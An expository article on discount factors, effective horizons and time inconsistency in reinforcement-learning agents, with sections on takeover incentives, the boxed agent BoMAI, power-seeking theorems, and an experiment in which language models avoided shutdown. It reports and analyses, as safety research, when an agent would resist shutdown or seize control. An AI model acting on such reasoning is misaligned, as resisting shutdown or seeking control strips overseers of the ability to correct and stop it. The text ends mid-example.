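# Discounting, planning horizons and time inconsistency in reinforcement-learning agents

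## Reward, discount schedules and the effective horizon

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting on its environment. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Because rewards arrive over time, the designer must decide how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. Designers usually discount, which means giving later rewards smaller weights. Economists have used the same method since the 1930s to model how people save and spend.

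The rate at which an agent's weights shrink is a good guide to how far ahead it plans for some agents and a very poor one for others. If the weights die away within a hundred steps, for example, the agent might be expected to plan about a hundred steps ahead. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, writes that an agent that multiplies the weight by 0.95 for each step of delay "can/will not plan farther than about 10-20 cycles ahead". Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, describe an effective horizon "far beyond which rewards are neglected". Identifying the agents for which this reading holds takes a few exact definitions.

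### Agent, policy and return

In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) describe an agent that chooses an action at each time step, after which the environment supplies an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of everything so far, and a policy assigns an action to every possible history. The history matters because the same action can earn different rewards at different times. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a diner who chooses pizza or Chinese food every evening. The diner prefers pizza but dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row, so a good policy has to take account of last night's dinner.

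A policy running in an environment produces a stream of rewards, or of expected rewards where chance plays a part. The return boils the stream down to one number. In the standard form, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, it is

return = (reward now) + γ × (reward in 1 step) + γ² × (reward in 2 steps) + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 at a delay of one step, about 0.35 at ten steps and less than 0.00003 at a hundred. This is exponential discounting. To say that an agent "prefers" one plan to another is shorthand: the weighted sum comes out higher for that plan.

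The formula comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson published it in 1937 in "A Note on Measurement of Utility". In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) write his model as a sum over future periods, in which the well-being from consumption k periods ahead has the weight (1/(1+ρ))^k. Here ρ is the person's discount rate, which works like an interest rate. The discount factor γ is 1/(1+ρ), so a rate of 1% per step corresponds to a γ of about 0.99.

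Samuelson had little faith in the model as psychology and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson wanted a way to measure utility and that the theory of choice over time was a by-product. Economists still adopted the model, which Frederick and colleagues attribute largely to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound-interest formula.

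### Why designers discount

Adding up rewards with equal weights can fail to rank policies when a task has no end. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 at every step and another earns 1 at every second step. Both sums are infinite, so they can't be used to rank the two policies. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first policy is worth 100 and the second about 50. Averaging the reward per step would also separate them, but Hutter points out that an average over a fixed lifetime is the same whether high rewards come early or late.

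A discount factor γ below 1 also lets the values be computed iteratively. The method starts with a guess at the value of every state, or situation the agent can be in. It then replaces each guess with the immediate reward plus γ times the guess for the next state, using either the best action or the one given by a fixed policy. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. After 100 rounds, the largest error is less than 0.003% of its original size at γ = 0.9, but could still be about 37% at γ = 0.99.

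Discounting can also represent the risk that the task ends. Suppose the task ends with probability 1 − γ after every step. A reward n steps away then arrives only if the task continues for n steps, which has probability γⁿ. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards therefore equals the discounted sum. Lattimore and Hutter offer this as the philosophical justification for exponential weights, since the agent may die at each step and does not care about what comes after. The argument assumes that the risk is constant and known. Fedus and colleagues show that uncertainty about the risk leads to other weights, including hyperbolic ones.

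The remaining reason for discounting concerns training. A learning agent seldom knows a state's long-run value, so it bases each estimate partly on its estimate for the next state. The discount factor γ controls how much of the next state's estimate, including its errors, carries over. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes two roles for γ, defining the objective and damping the updates. It gives the usual setting as 0.99 or 0.995.

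In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) generated 1,000 small random worlds on a four-by-four grid and estimated the value of each state from a limited number of recorded walks. The true values used γ = 0.99, but when there were few walks, a lower γ gave more accurate estimates. They explained this for a basic learning rule by proving that lowering γ has exactly the same effect as keeping it unchanged and adding a penalty on large value estimates, once the rewards and learning rate are rescaled. The benefit of a lower γ shrank when the data covered the states unevenly.

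Larger systems show a similar trade-off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports that larger discount factors made long-range planning easier but learning less stable for an agent that tunes a genetic algorithm while it runs. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), practitioners generally find that a discount factor below 1 stabilizes training even when the objective is undiscounted.

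This weakens the case for reading γ as a planning limit. Where the real goal is an undiscounted total, Wang and colleagues treat γ as a choice about estimation rather than a property of the task. A system's γ may then reflect how noisy the training data were, in which case an outsider can infer little from it about how far ahead the designers wanted the agent to look.

### Sliding and fixed-date schedules

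Exponential weights are one discount schedule among many. To cover them all, write d(k,t) for the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward arriving at step t. With r(t) for the reward at step t, the agent at step k ranks its options by

V(k) = d(k,k)·r(k) + d(k,k+1)·r(k+1) + d(k,k+2)·r(k+2) + …

In Samuelson's model, the discount weights depend only on the delay, t − k. Lattimore and Hutter let them depend on k as well, so that an agent can become more or less far-sighted with age. They give the example of children, who plan a few months or at most years ahead, while adults also think about retirement.

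A discount schedule is sliding if the weight on a reward depends only on the delay before it arrives. Someone who always cares about the coming week and nothing later has a sliding schedule, because that week moves forward as time passes. In a fixed-date schedule, the weight depends only on the date the reward arrives. Someone who cares about everything up to the day they retire and nothing afterwards has this kind of schedule. The definition allows an agent to multiply all its weights at a given step by the same positive number, since this doesn't change how it ranks its options.

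| Schedule | Weight d(k,t) | Sliding? | Fixed-date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^(t−k) | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t−k)) | yes | no |
| Moving window | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | yes | no |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 until a set date, then 0 | no | yes |

In the hyperbolic row, κ is a positive number that sets how steeply the weights fall. The window in the third row is longer than one step.

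Exponential discounting appears in both columns because γ^(t−k) equals γ^t divided by γ^k. At step k, γ^k is the same for every reward being compared, so it cancels and leaves γ^t, which depends only on the date.

### Three measures of the effective horizon

Exponential discount weights never reach zero, so there is no last step that counts. An effective horizon serves as a substitute for that last step, and it has several definitions in the literature. They all start from the total weight, which for exponential discounting is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

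That total is the most common measure of the effective horizon. Hutter calls it the quasi-horizon and defines it for any discount schedule as the total weight from the present step onward divided by the weight of the present step. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, so the total weight is the same as for an agent that counts 100 steps in full and ignores the rest. Under the risk interpretation, it is also the average number of steps before the task ends.

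Hutter's effective horizon is the number of steps H that splits the total discount weight in half. Under geometric discounting, the share of the weight left after the first H steps is γ^H. Setting γ^H = 1/2 gives H = ln 2 / ln(1/γ), the half-life of the schedule.

The half is arbitrary, and the horizon can instead be defined as the delay beyond which only a share ε of the weight remains. That delay is ln(1/ε) / ln(1/γ). *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a software demonstration of general reinforcement-learning agents, uses this definition and interprets it as how far ahead the agent can plan while still taking into account a proportion 1 − ε of the available return.

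| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Half-life | Delay beyond which 1% of the weight remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 7 steps | 44 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 458 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 4,603 steps |

The figures are rounded to the nearest step. Within a row they differ by a factor of more than six, so an agent's "horizon" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used. Hutter's agent with γ = 0.95 has a half-life of 13.5 steps and a quasi-horizon of 20, which fits his 10 to 20 cycles, but its horizon is 90 steps by the 1% measure.

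A more serious reason not to treat these numbers as a limit on planning is that all three depend only on the discount weights, not on the size of the rewards. A period's share of the total weight equals its share of the return only if rewards are spread evenly over time. If most of an agent's rewards lie beyond the 1% mark, most of its return can come from there.

Some schedules have no finite horizon of this kind. Hyperbolic weights with κ = 1 are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so no finite number of steps accounts for half of it. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising each weight to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite. With exponential weights, the horizon stays the same throughout the agent's life, whereas with some fixed-date schedules it lengthens as the agent ages.

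### A preference that reverses

With hyperbolic weights and κ = 1, a reward n steps away has weight 1/(1+n). An agent choosing between a reward of 1 at delay 10 and a reward of 1.5 at delay 11 values the smaller at 1/11, or 0.091, and the larger at 1.5/12, or 0.125, so it plans to wait for the larger one.

Ten steps later, the smaller reward is available immediately and the larger one is a step away. They are now worth 1 and 0.75, so the agent takes the smaller one, even though nothing unexpected has happened in the environment. The agent prefers the larger reward for most of the wait. When the smaller reward is two steps away, the larger is still worth more, at 0.375 against 0.333. When the smaller reward is one step away, both are worth 0.5.

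An agent is time-inconsistent if it wants to depart from its earlier plan without having learned anything unexpected. Lattimore and Hutter call a discount schedule time-consistent if the weights at every step give the same best policies in every environment.

People and pigeons show a similar pattern. Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone who may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. They caution that the experiments they cite collected both preferences at the same time, so inferring that people would change their minds a month later requires assuming that the discount schedule moves forward with time, with delays always measured from the present.

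A fixed-date schedule shows why the assumption matters. In this example, a reward at date t has weight 1/(1+t), with dates counted from the agent's first step. At that step, the agent has both of the preferences above. It prefers a reward of 1 immediately to 1.5 at the next step, and 1.5 at date 11 to 1 at date 10. When date 10 arrives, the weights are still 1/11 and 1/12, so the agent waits for the larger reward as planned.

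Exponential weights prevent this reversal even though they are always measured from the current step. When the smaller reward is n steps away, the agent compares γⁿ with 1.5γⁿ⁺¹. Dividing both by γⁿ leaves 1 and 1.5γ, so the choice doesn't depend on n. The agent waits for the larger reward if γ is above 2/3 and takes the smaller one if γ is below 2/3. The same division works for any two rewards a fixed number of steps apart. Hyperbolic weights allow the reversal because the ratio between neighbouring weights changes with distance, from 11/12 at ten steps to 1/2 at zero.

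In a 1937 passage that Fievet quotes, Samuelson remarks that a person who discounts exponentially, starting afresh from each new present, will make the same spending decisions as one who fixed them all at the start. Robert Strotz later showed that, among schedules that measure delay from the current moment, only exponential ones guarantee this. The guarantee also requires γ to stay constant, as Frederick and colleagues note. An agent that uses γ = 0.9 at first and γ = 0.5 ten steps later discounts exponentially both times, but it plans to wait for the reward of 1.5 and then takes the reward of 1.

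## An exponential discounter offered a large, distant reward

At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 69 to 458 steps, depending on the measure, and a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.00004. The agent will still give up a reward of 1 now for a reward of a million in 1,000 steps, because the million is worth about 43 now. Under exponential discounting, the discount factor and the size of the rewards together determine exactly how far ahead the agent looks.

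### The break-even delay

Suppose an agent can have a reward r now or a larger reward R after n steps, with everything else unchanged. It waits if γⁿR is greater than r. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n < ln(R/r) / ln(1/γ)

The right-hand side is the break-even delay, the longest delay at which the agent still prefers the larger reward. The table gives this delay, rounded to the nearest step, for four discount factors.

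| γ | R is 10 times r | 1,000 times | A million times | A billion times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 66 | 131 | 197 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 135 | 269 | 404 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 687 | 1,375 | 2,062 |
| 0.999 | 2,301 | 6,904 | 13,809 | 20,713 |

At γ = 0.99, the agent will wait up to about 1,375 steps for a reward a million times larger than an immediate one, which is three times the longest of its effective horizons. The longest wait it will accept grows slowly with the size of the later reward. Each doubling of that reward adds one half-life, or 69 steps, and each tenfold increase adds 229. To make the agent wait 10,000 steps, the later reward would have to be about 4 × 10⁴³ times as large as the immediate one.

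The discount factor affects the break-even delay much more than the reward ratio does. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes every break-even delay about ten times longer. To get the same increase by changing only the reward, the ratio would have to be raised to the tenth power, for example from a thousand to 10³⁰. The delay in real time also depends on the length of a step. A delay of 687 steps is about 11 minutes for an agent that acts once a second and nearly two years for one that acts once a day.

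In the formula, r and R are gains over what the agent would otherwise receive at those steps. Suppose an agent earns 10 at every step and can raise the reward for a single step, either to 11 now or to 12 later. The gains are 1 and 2, so at γ = 0.99 it waits up to about 69 steps for the larger one. Using the ratio of total rewards, 12/11, would wrongly give about 9 steps.

### Gains that last

Some actions bring a lasting improvement rather than a single reward. Suppose an agent pays a cost c now and, starting n steps later, receives an extra Δ at every step for ever. The extra rewards are worth γⁿ(Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …), which adds up to γⁿΔ/(1−γ). The agent pays if

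γⁿΔ/(1−γ) > c

which means that n must be less than ln(Δ/((1−γ)c)) / ln(1/γ). At γ = 0.99, dividing by 1−γ multiplies the stake by 100. The agent will pay one step's worth of the gain for an improvement that starts up to 458 steps later. It will pay ten steps' worth if the improvement starts within 229 steps. It will not pay 100 steps' worth even for an improvement that starts at once.

The 458-step limit matches the 1% horizon, because the weights beyond it add up to 1, the weight of the present step.

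The agent's reach is shorter if it has to keep paying until the improvement begins. Giving up c at each of the n steps costs c(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) in total, and the condition becomes

n < ln(1 + Δ/c) / ln(1/γ)

If Δ equals c, an agent with γ = 0.99 will invest for at most 69 steps, compared with 458 when it incurs c only once.

### Uncertain, capped and growing rewards

If the larger reward arrives with probability p, an agent that maximises its expected return compares γⁿpR with r, so the ratio in the break-even formula becomes pR/r. At γ = 0.99, a one-in-ten chance shortens the break-even delay by 229 steps, whatever the size of the reward. The agent will wait up to 687 steps for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million, the same as for a guaranteed reward of a thousand.

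A risk that recurs at every step lowers a reward's expected value more over longer delays. If the reward has a 1% chance of vanishing at each step, its expected weight is multiplied by 0.99 × 0.99 per step instead of 0.99. This halves every break-even delay, and the one for a thousandfold reward falls from 687 steps to 344. The calculation assumes that the risk is known. An unknown risk can produce hyperbolic weights, which have a different break-even delay.

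Many formal models, like Lattimore and Hutter's, also keep rewards between 0 and 1. Hutter notes that any other bounded range can be rescaled to this one. The cap limits the larger reward but not the ratio between the two rewards, since the smaller one can be close to zero. At γ = 0.99, an agent will wait about 687 steps for the maximum reward of 1 if the alternative is 0.001, but only about 69 steps if the alternative is 0.5.

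When rewards are capped, an agent will also pursue a distant lasting gain only if it has to give up little immediate reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible gain is 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, that gain justifies a single immediate loss of 1 if it starts within 458 steps, a loss of 0.001 if it starts within about 1,146 steps, and a loss of one millionth if it starts within about 1,833 steps.

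Rewards that grow during the wait can remove the limit. Suppose the reward available after n steps is r × gⁿ, where g is the growth factor per step. Its present value is r × (γg)ⁿ. If g is greater than 1/γ, this value rises with n, so a longer wait is always better. At γ = 0.99, growth of just over 1% per step is enough. If g equals 1/γ, the agent is indifferent between all delays.

Capping rewards restores the limit on delay. When γ is 0.99, a reward that starts at 0.001 and grows by a factor of 1/γ per step reaches a cap of 1 after 687 steps. This equals the break-even delay for a reward ratio of a thousand, because growth at this rate exactly offsets the discount.

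### Hutter's 10 to 20 cycles

Hutter remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 cannot or will not plan more than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. By these formulas, the remark is accurate when the agent chooses between rewards of similar size. The agent breaks even on a 10-step wait when the later reward is 1.67 times as large as the immediate one, and on a 20-step wait when it is 2.79 times as large. The remark fails when the later reward is much larger, since the agent will wait up to 134 steps for a reward a thousand times the immediate one.

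The remark is wrong even when rewards are capped. For example, an agent with γ = 0.95 that can have 0.001 now or 1 after 100 steps will wait, because the later reward has a present value of about 0.006.

Hutter reasons from the bound that, with rewards between 0 and 1, those more than 20 steps away can make up at most 36% of the highest value an agent with γ = 0.95 could achieve. The bound is correct, but 36% of the highest possible value can still be far more than the nearer rewards provide.

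Board games are an example, since the reward often comes only at the end. Hutter writes that an effective horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but "definitely insufficient for chess". This is true of a program that stops searching after five moves, but not of an agent that calculates its return exactly and receives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. With a half-life of five moves, a win 40 moves away still has a weight of 0.004, and since the agent can get no other reward, it plays to win.

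Discounting does make this agent impatient. It would rather have an even chance of winning at once than a certain win more than five moves later. The half-life determines how much the agent will give up to win sooner, but there is no distance beyond which it ignores the result. An agent that learns from experience may still fail to detect the faint signal from a distant reward, but that limit comes from training.

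### Short horizons as a safety measure

Whether an agent ignores distant rewards or only values them less matters for AI safety. Some researchers worry that a capable agent would seize control of its surroundings to secure its own reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe the extreme case, in which an agent takes over the world and gives itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life. The agent would sacrifice some reward for a lasting but delayed gain. If its discount factor were low enough, it would value that gain less than the reward it gave up, so a short horizon might remove the motive.

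The argument is strongest when rewards have a cap and the agent is already doing well. Suppose the maximum reward is 1 and the agent earns u per step from its normal work. To take control, it would have to earn nothing for n steps, and it would then earn 1 at every step. Continuing its normal work is worth u/(1−γ), and taking control is worth γⁿ/(1−γ), so the agent takes control only if γⁿ is greater than u. At γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 0.5 would spend at most 68 steps on a takeover, and an agent that earns 0.9 would spend at most 10. A takeover that required 1,000 steps would be worthwhile only for an agent that earned less than about 0.00004.

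The limit is sensitive to how much reward the agent gives up while pursuing control. If it lost only 1% of its reward of 0.5 during the attempt, the limit would rise from 69 steps to 459. The risk of failure lowers the limit. If a failed attempt leaves the agent with nothing, the chance of success must be greater than u for the attempt to be worthwhile, even for an agent that hardly discounts at all. In that case, the decision depends mainly on the cap and the agent's already good position, and little on the discount factor.

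#### Bounded episodes

Cohen and colleagues go further and design an agent that no stake in the outside world, however large, would motivate. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), works in episodes with a fixed number of steps and maximises its undiscounted reward for the current episode. Exponential discounting gives every later reward a positive weight, so a large enough reward can make up for a long delay, but BoMAI gives all rewards after the current episode a weight of zero, so their size makes no difference.

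Short episodes would not be enough if the agent could take control before the episode ended. BoMAI therefore runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its observations and rewards. If someone presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives zero reward for the remaining steps. Its actions can therefore affect the outside world only after it has received every reward it was trying to maximize.

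The agent also has to believe this. BoMAI learns a model of the world from experience, and in some models that would fit its past data perfectly, the reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. An agent with such a model might trick the operator into starting a process that later changes the memory. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues give a lower initial probability to models that need more memory during an episode, because they assume the dangerous models need more memory than the true one. They prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as this penalty increases. The guarantee covers only the long run, and they describe the algorithm as "not remotely tractable".

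Counting only the current episode makes BoMAI less useful. It has no reason to learn things that would help only in later episodes, so a human mentor takes over for whole episodes when there is a lot to learn. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which extends the work, notes that the results about BoMAI's intelligence depend critically on this information-seeking exploration. The operator must also score each answer before leaving the room. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this rewards convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

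#### Regulating long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that the incentive to deceive people and thwart human control arises for long-term planning agents in general, including those that do not use reinforcement learning. Because tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable agents of this kind, the article proposes a legal ban on building them and strict controls on the resources needed to do so. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) agrees that nobody should develop such agents, which it describes as able to plan over long periods far more effectively than humans.

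A regulator could not enforce a rule of this kind by setting a maximum γ, because the break-even delay depends on the stake, and its length in real time depends on how often the agent acts. More fundamentally, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that changing the reward function can reproduce the same best policies at a different discount factor.

The construction starts with the long-run value of each state under the original rewards and discount factor. The new reward for a state is its long-run value minus the new discount factor times the value of the best available next state. With these rewards and the new discount factor, the long-run values and the best actions stay the same. In effect, the agent gets immediate rewards for progress towards distant goals. An agent with γ = 0.1 can therefore behave exactly like one with γ = 0.99. A short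 horizon offers protection only if the reward function does not reward steps towards control.

#### Avoiding shutdown

Opponents of the short-horizon argument can also point to forms of control that an agent can gain soon and with little effort, such as preventing shutdown. Turner and colleagues study these by defining a state's power as how well an agent could do from that state, on average, across many possible reward functions. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1.

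At every discount factor, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent is stuck with one random reward, and a state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can settle in the better of two states. In the left-hand room, the agent can stay in only one of the two states and must leave the other each time it enters. The power of the state where it can stay is 2/3 at γ = 0 and falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1. Discounting therefore affects how the two rooms compare, but shutdown has the least power in every case.

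Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, at any discount factor, states with more options tend to have more power, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. "Tend" here means that, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the one with fewer. These results require one part of the environment to contain an exact copy of the options in another, a condition that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. The results apply to more environments when the agent maximises its average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. In that case, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. The claim that agents with γ close to 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

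The results that hold at every γ compare options with matching delays, so an agent gives up nothing by keeping more of them open. The break-even delay therefore has no limit, and a low discount factor gives no protection. This changes when gaining power requires a detour, as it does for most reward functions in an example from Turner and colleagues. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that agents may gather short-term power when γ is near 0 and long-term power when it is near 1.

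Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* considers agents that must sacrifice something to influence whether their shutdown button is pressed. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when the button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice at earlier steps to influence the button at later ones. The theorem's main assumptions are that the agent can rank any two options, that its rankings are consistent, and that it cares only about how well it does at each step and when it shuts down. The theorem does not require exponential discounting.

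In Thornley's example, an agent that tries to discover facts can either discover 50 now and then shut down, or spend this step preventing the shutdown and discover 101 at the next step. Thornley argues that any reasonably useful agent should prefer 101 facts at the next step to 50 now. But an agent with this preference will also give up the 50 facts to avoid being shut down. An exponential discounter has this preference whenever γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495, so even an agent with a half-life of one step (γ = 0.5) has it.

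Thornley finds the idea of training impatient agents promising, but notes that impatience also makes them less useful. An agent that cared only about the next step would seem to be "flailing wildly", since each of its actions starts a new step. Thornley writes that for impatience to work, people would have to ensure that manipulating the button always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

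The largest one-time loss of reward the agent would accept now depends on how much it stands to gain. The table below lists this loss for an agent that earns 0.9 per step. The maximum is 1, except in the last row, where there is no maximum.

| What the agent gains | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids a permanent shutdown at the next step | 89 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Earns the maximum from the next step onward | 9.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
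| Earns the maximum from 500 steps away | 0.07 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Earns an extra 1,000 per step from 500 steps away | 657 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The short-horizon argument is strong when the takeover is distant. At γ = 0.9, an extra reward of 1,000 per step that starts 500 steps away isn't worth giving up any noticeable reward now. Such a takeover would be attractive only if its reward were astronomically large, the plan required giving up almost no reward, or γ were much higher.

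The argument is much weaker for shutdown. An agent that earns 0.9 per step has little to gain from taking control but a great deal to lose from being switched off. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 also limits the agent's loss in any one step to 0.9, so deterring it from resisting shutdown at γ = 0.99 would take a loss lasting many steps. A one-step loss is enough only if γ is 0.5 or lower, and an agent with so low a γ would be of little use for most tasks.

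#### Recent objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions how much we can learn about real agents from Turner and colleagues' theorems. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than either room, so by the same theorem most arrangements of rewards favour entering it, at every discount factor. If the theorem predicted behaviour well, designers could make agents safe by giving them a Dreamland. If agents would instead see its states as much the same, the number of options is a poor guide to whether they would avoid shutdown.

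In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad also questions the experimental evidence that AI systems resist shutdown. In one study he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. They stood to gain only a few more answers, so a distant reward was not needed to produce the behaviour. But it may have come from unclear instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated it in three leading models by explaining how to comply with the shutdown request. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that better evidence would help show whether that loss is justified.

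Thorstad's other objection is that an agent that cared about people would weigh harm to them against what it could gain by taking control. Similarly, people who want money usually won't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because they also care about other people and the law. To expect a catastrophe, he argues, one has to show that the agent would give such harm far too little weight, or that it could gain enough to outweigh it.

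If an exponential discounter's gains are capped, a designer can easily calculate how large a penalty for harming people must be. At γ = 0.99, gains of at most 1 per step have a discounted total of at most 100, so an immediate penalty of more than 100 would outweigh them. Rewards restricted to between 0 and 1 cannot include a penalty that large at a single step. The designer would have to allow large negative rewards and ensure that the agent recognises the harm when it plans.

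## A Dota 2 player and a learner with discount factor zero

The calculations so far assume an agent that maximises its discounted return exactly. Trained systems only approximate this, because they learn from limited experience and because training can reward behaviour that the discounted return does not count. The chosen discount factor may therefore be a poor guide to the horizon of the resulting behaviour. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, had a discount factor very close to 1, and its designers could measure the effect of changing it. A much smaller learner, built to test a safety problem, had a discount factor of zero but still sometimes gave up immediate reward for later reward.

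### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. The AI company OpenAI trained a neural network to play all five positions on a team, mostly by having it play against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

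Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second and the network acts on every fourth frame, so it makes 7.5 decisions a second and about 20,000 in a game. The network does not search through possible future moves as a chess program does, so any foresight has to come from training.

OpenAI (2018), the blog post that introduced the company's Dota 2 player, reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during the latest training run. This increased the half-life from 346 steps to 2,310, or from 46 seconds to about five minutes. Both horizons were long for the time; the longest half-life in the paper that introduced the player's learning algorithm was half a second.

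Berner and colleagues give larger figures for the final system, partly because they use a different measure. They multiply 1/(1−γ) by the length of a step, 0.133 seconds, and report that this horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds over the project. The table compares the settings in the same terms. Its last column gives the weight that an agent at the start of a 45-minute game places on a reward at the end.

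| γ | 1/(1−γ) in game time | Half-life | Weight of the end of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 (2018, before the increase) | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.9997 (2018, after the increase) | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 0.002 |
| 0.99984 (2019, final setting) | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 0.04 |

Even the longest of these horizons is less than a third of a game. An agent can still play for a later advantage, since by the break-even formula one with γ = 0.9997 would give up a reward for one ten times as large up to 17 minutes later. OpenAI saw the system repeatedly give up the part of the map that was easiest for it to defend to control the part that was easiest for its opponents to defend. The system also gathered its players to attack towers when they could have been collecting gold. OpenAI took this as evidence that the system was "truly optimizing over a long horizon".

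The reward function complicates that conclusion. The agent was rewarded for kills, gold and other signs of progress as well as for winning, so many useful actions earned rewards long before the game ended. Turner and colleagues' construction similarly uses rewards for progress in place of a high discount factor. In a simpler one-against-one version of the game, an agent that OpenAI rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and reached a skill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best agent. In the full game, hand-written rules also decided which items to buy, one of a player's longer-term choices.

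#### Changing only the horizon

Berner and colleagues tested the effect of γ more directly by taking an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continuing its training with horizons of 45, 90, 180, 360 and 720 seconds. They started from a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead. Agents with longer horizons won more of their games against the original agent, although the gains shrank at the longest horizons. They concluded that the system could learn to maximise rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead.

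The experiment is good evidence that a higher γ improved play. It is weaker evidence about how far ahead the agent looked, because win rate measures skill, and an agent can play better without looking further ahead.

In a second training run, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Its horizon rose only from 180 to 360 seconds, yet it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, whose horizon was 840 seconds. Ranking the two agents by γ alone would have put the weaker one first. The comparison isn't clean, however, because OpenAI Five had gone through ten months of changes to the game and the network, and Rerun had not.

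Berner and colleagues also looked for plans inside the agent. An agent attacking a tower may intend to destroy it, or may just be doing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. To tell these cases apart, they trained small networks to predict, from the agent's internal state, whether each of its characters would soon help destroy a given building. In the first game against the world champions, the predictions for two characters rose as they attacked a tower and fell when opponents chased them away. The agent's internal state therefore held information about what it was going to do. But these predictions discounted events with a horizon of two minutes, so they don't show whether the agent had plans for the end of the game.

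### Why a lower discount factor can produce better plans

OpenAI wanted its agent to win whole games but began training with a γ that gave the end of the game almost no weight. Amit and colleagues compare this choice to earlier work in which γ rises as learning progresses. A low γ limits the effect of poor estimates early in training, and designers can raise it as the estimates improve.

OpenAI Five depended heavily on such estimates. The machines that ran its games sent back data in segments of 256 steps, or 34 seconds. Training relied on the network's predictions of any rewards after the end of a segment. A win could therefore influence the opening moves only through a long chain of predictions, and an error in one could spread to the others.

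*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) still describes unstable training as a drawback of setting γ close to 1. However, developers often train language models without discounting.

#### Planning with an inaccurate model

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues explained in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) how a plan made with a shorter horizon can be better than one made with a longer horizon, even when both are judged over the longer horizon. Their agent is given the rewards but must estimate from data where each action leads, and it then calculates the best plan for that estimated world. If the data are limited, the plan may depend on a few lucky observations.

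Suppose action A gives a reward of 5 immediately. Action B gives nothing at first but has a 2% chance of opening a room that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. The designer cares about the return at γ = 0.99. The room is worth 99 and B is worth about 2, so A is better.

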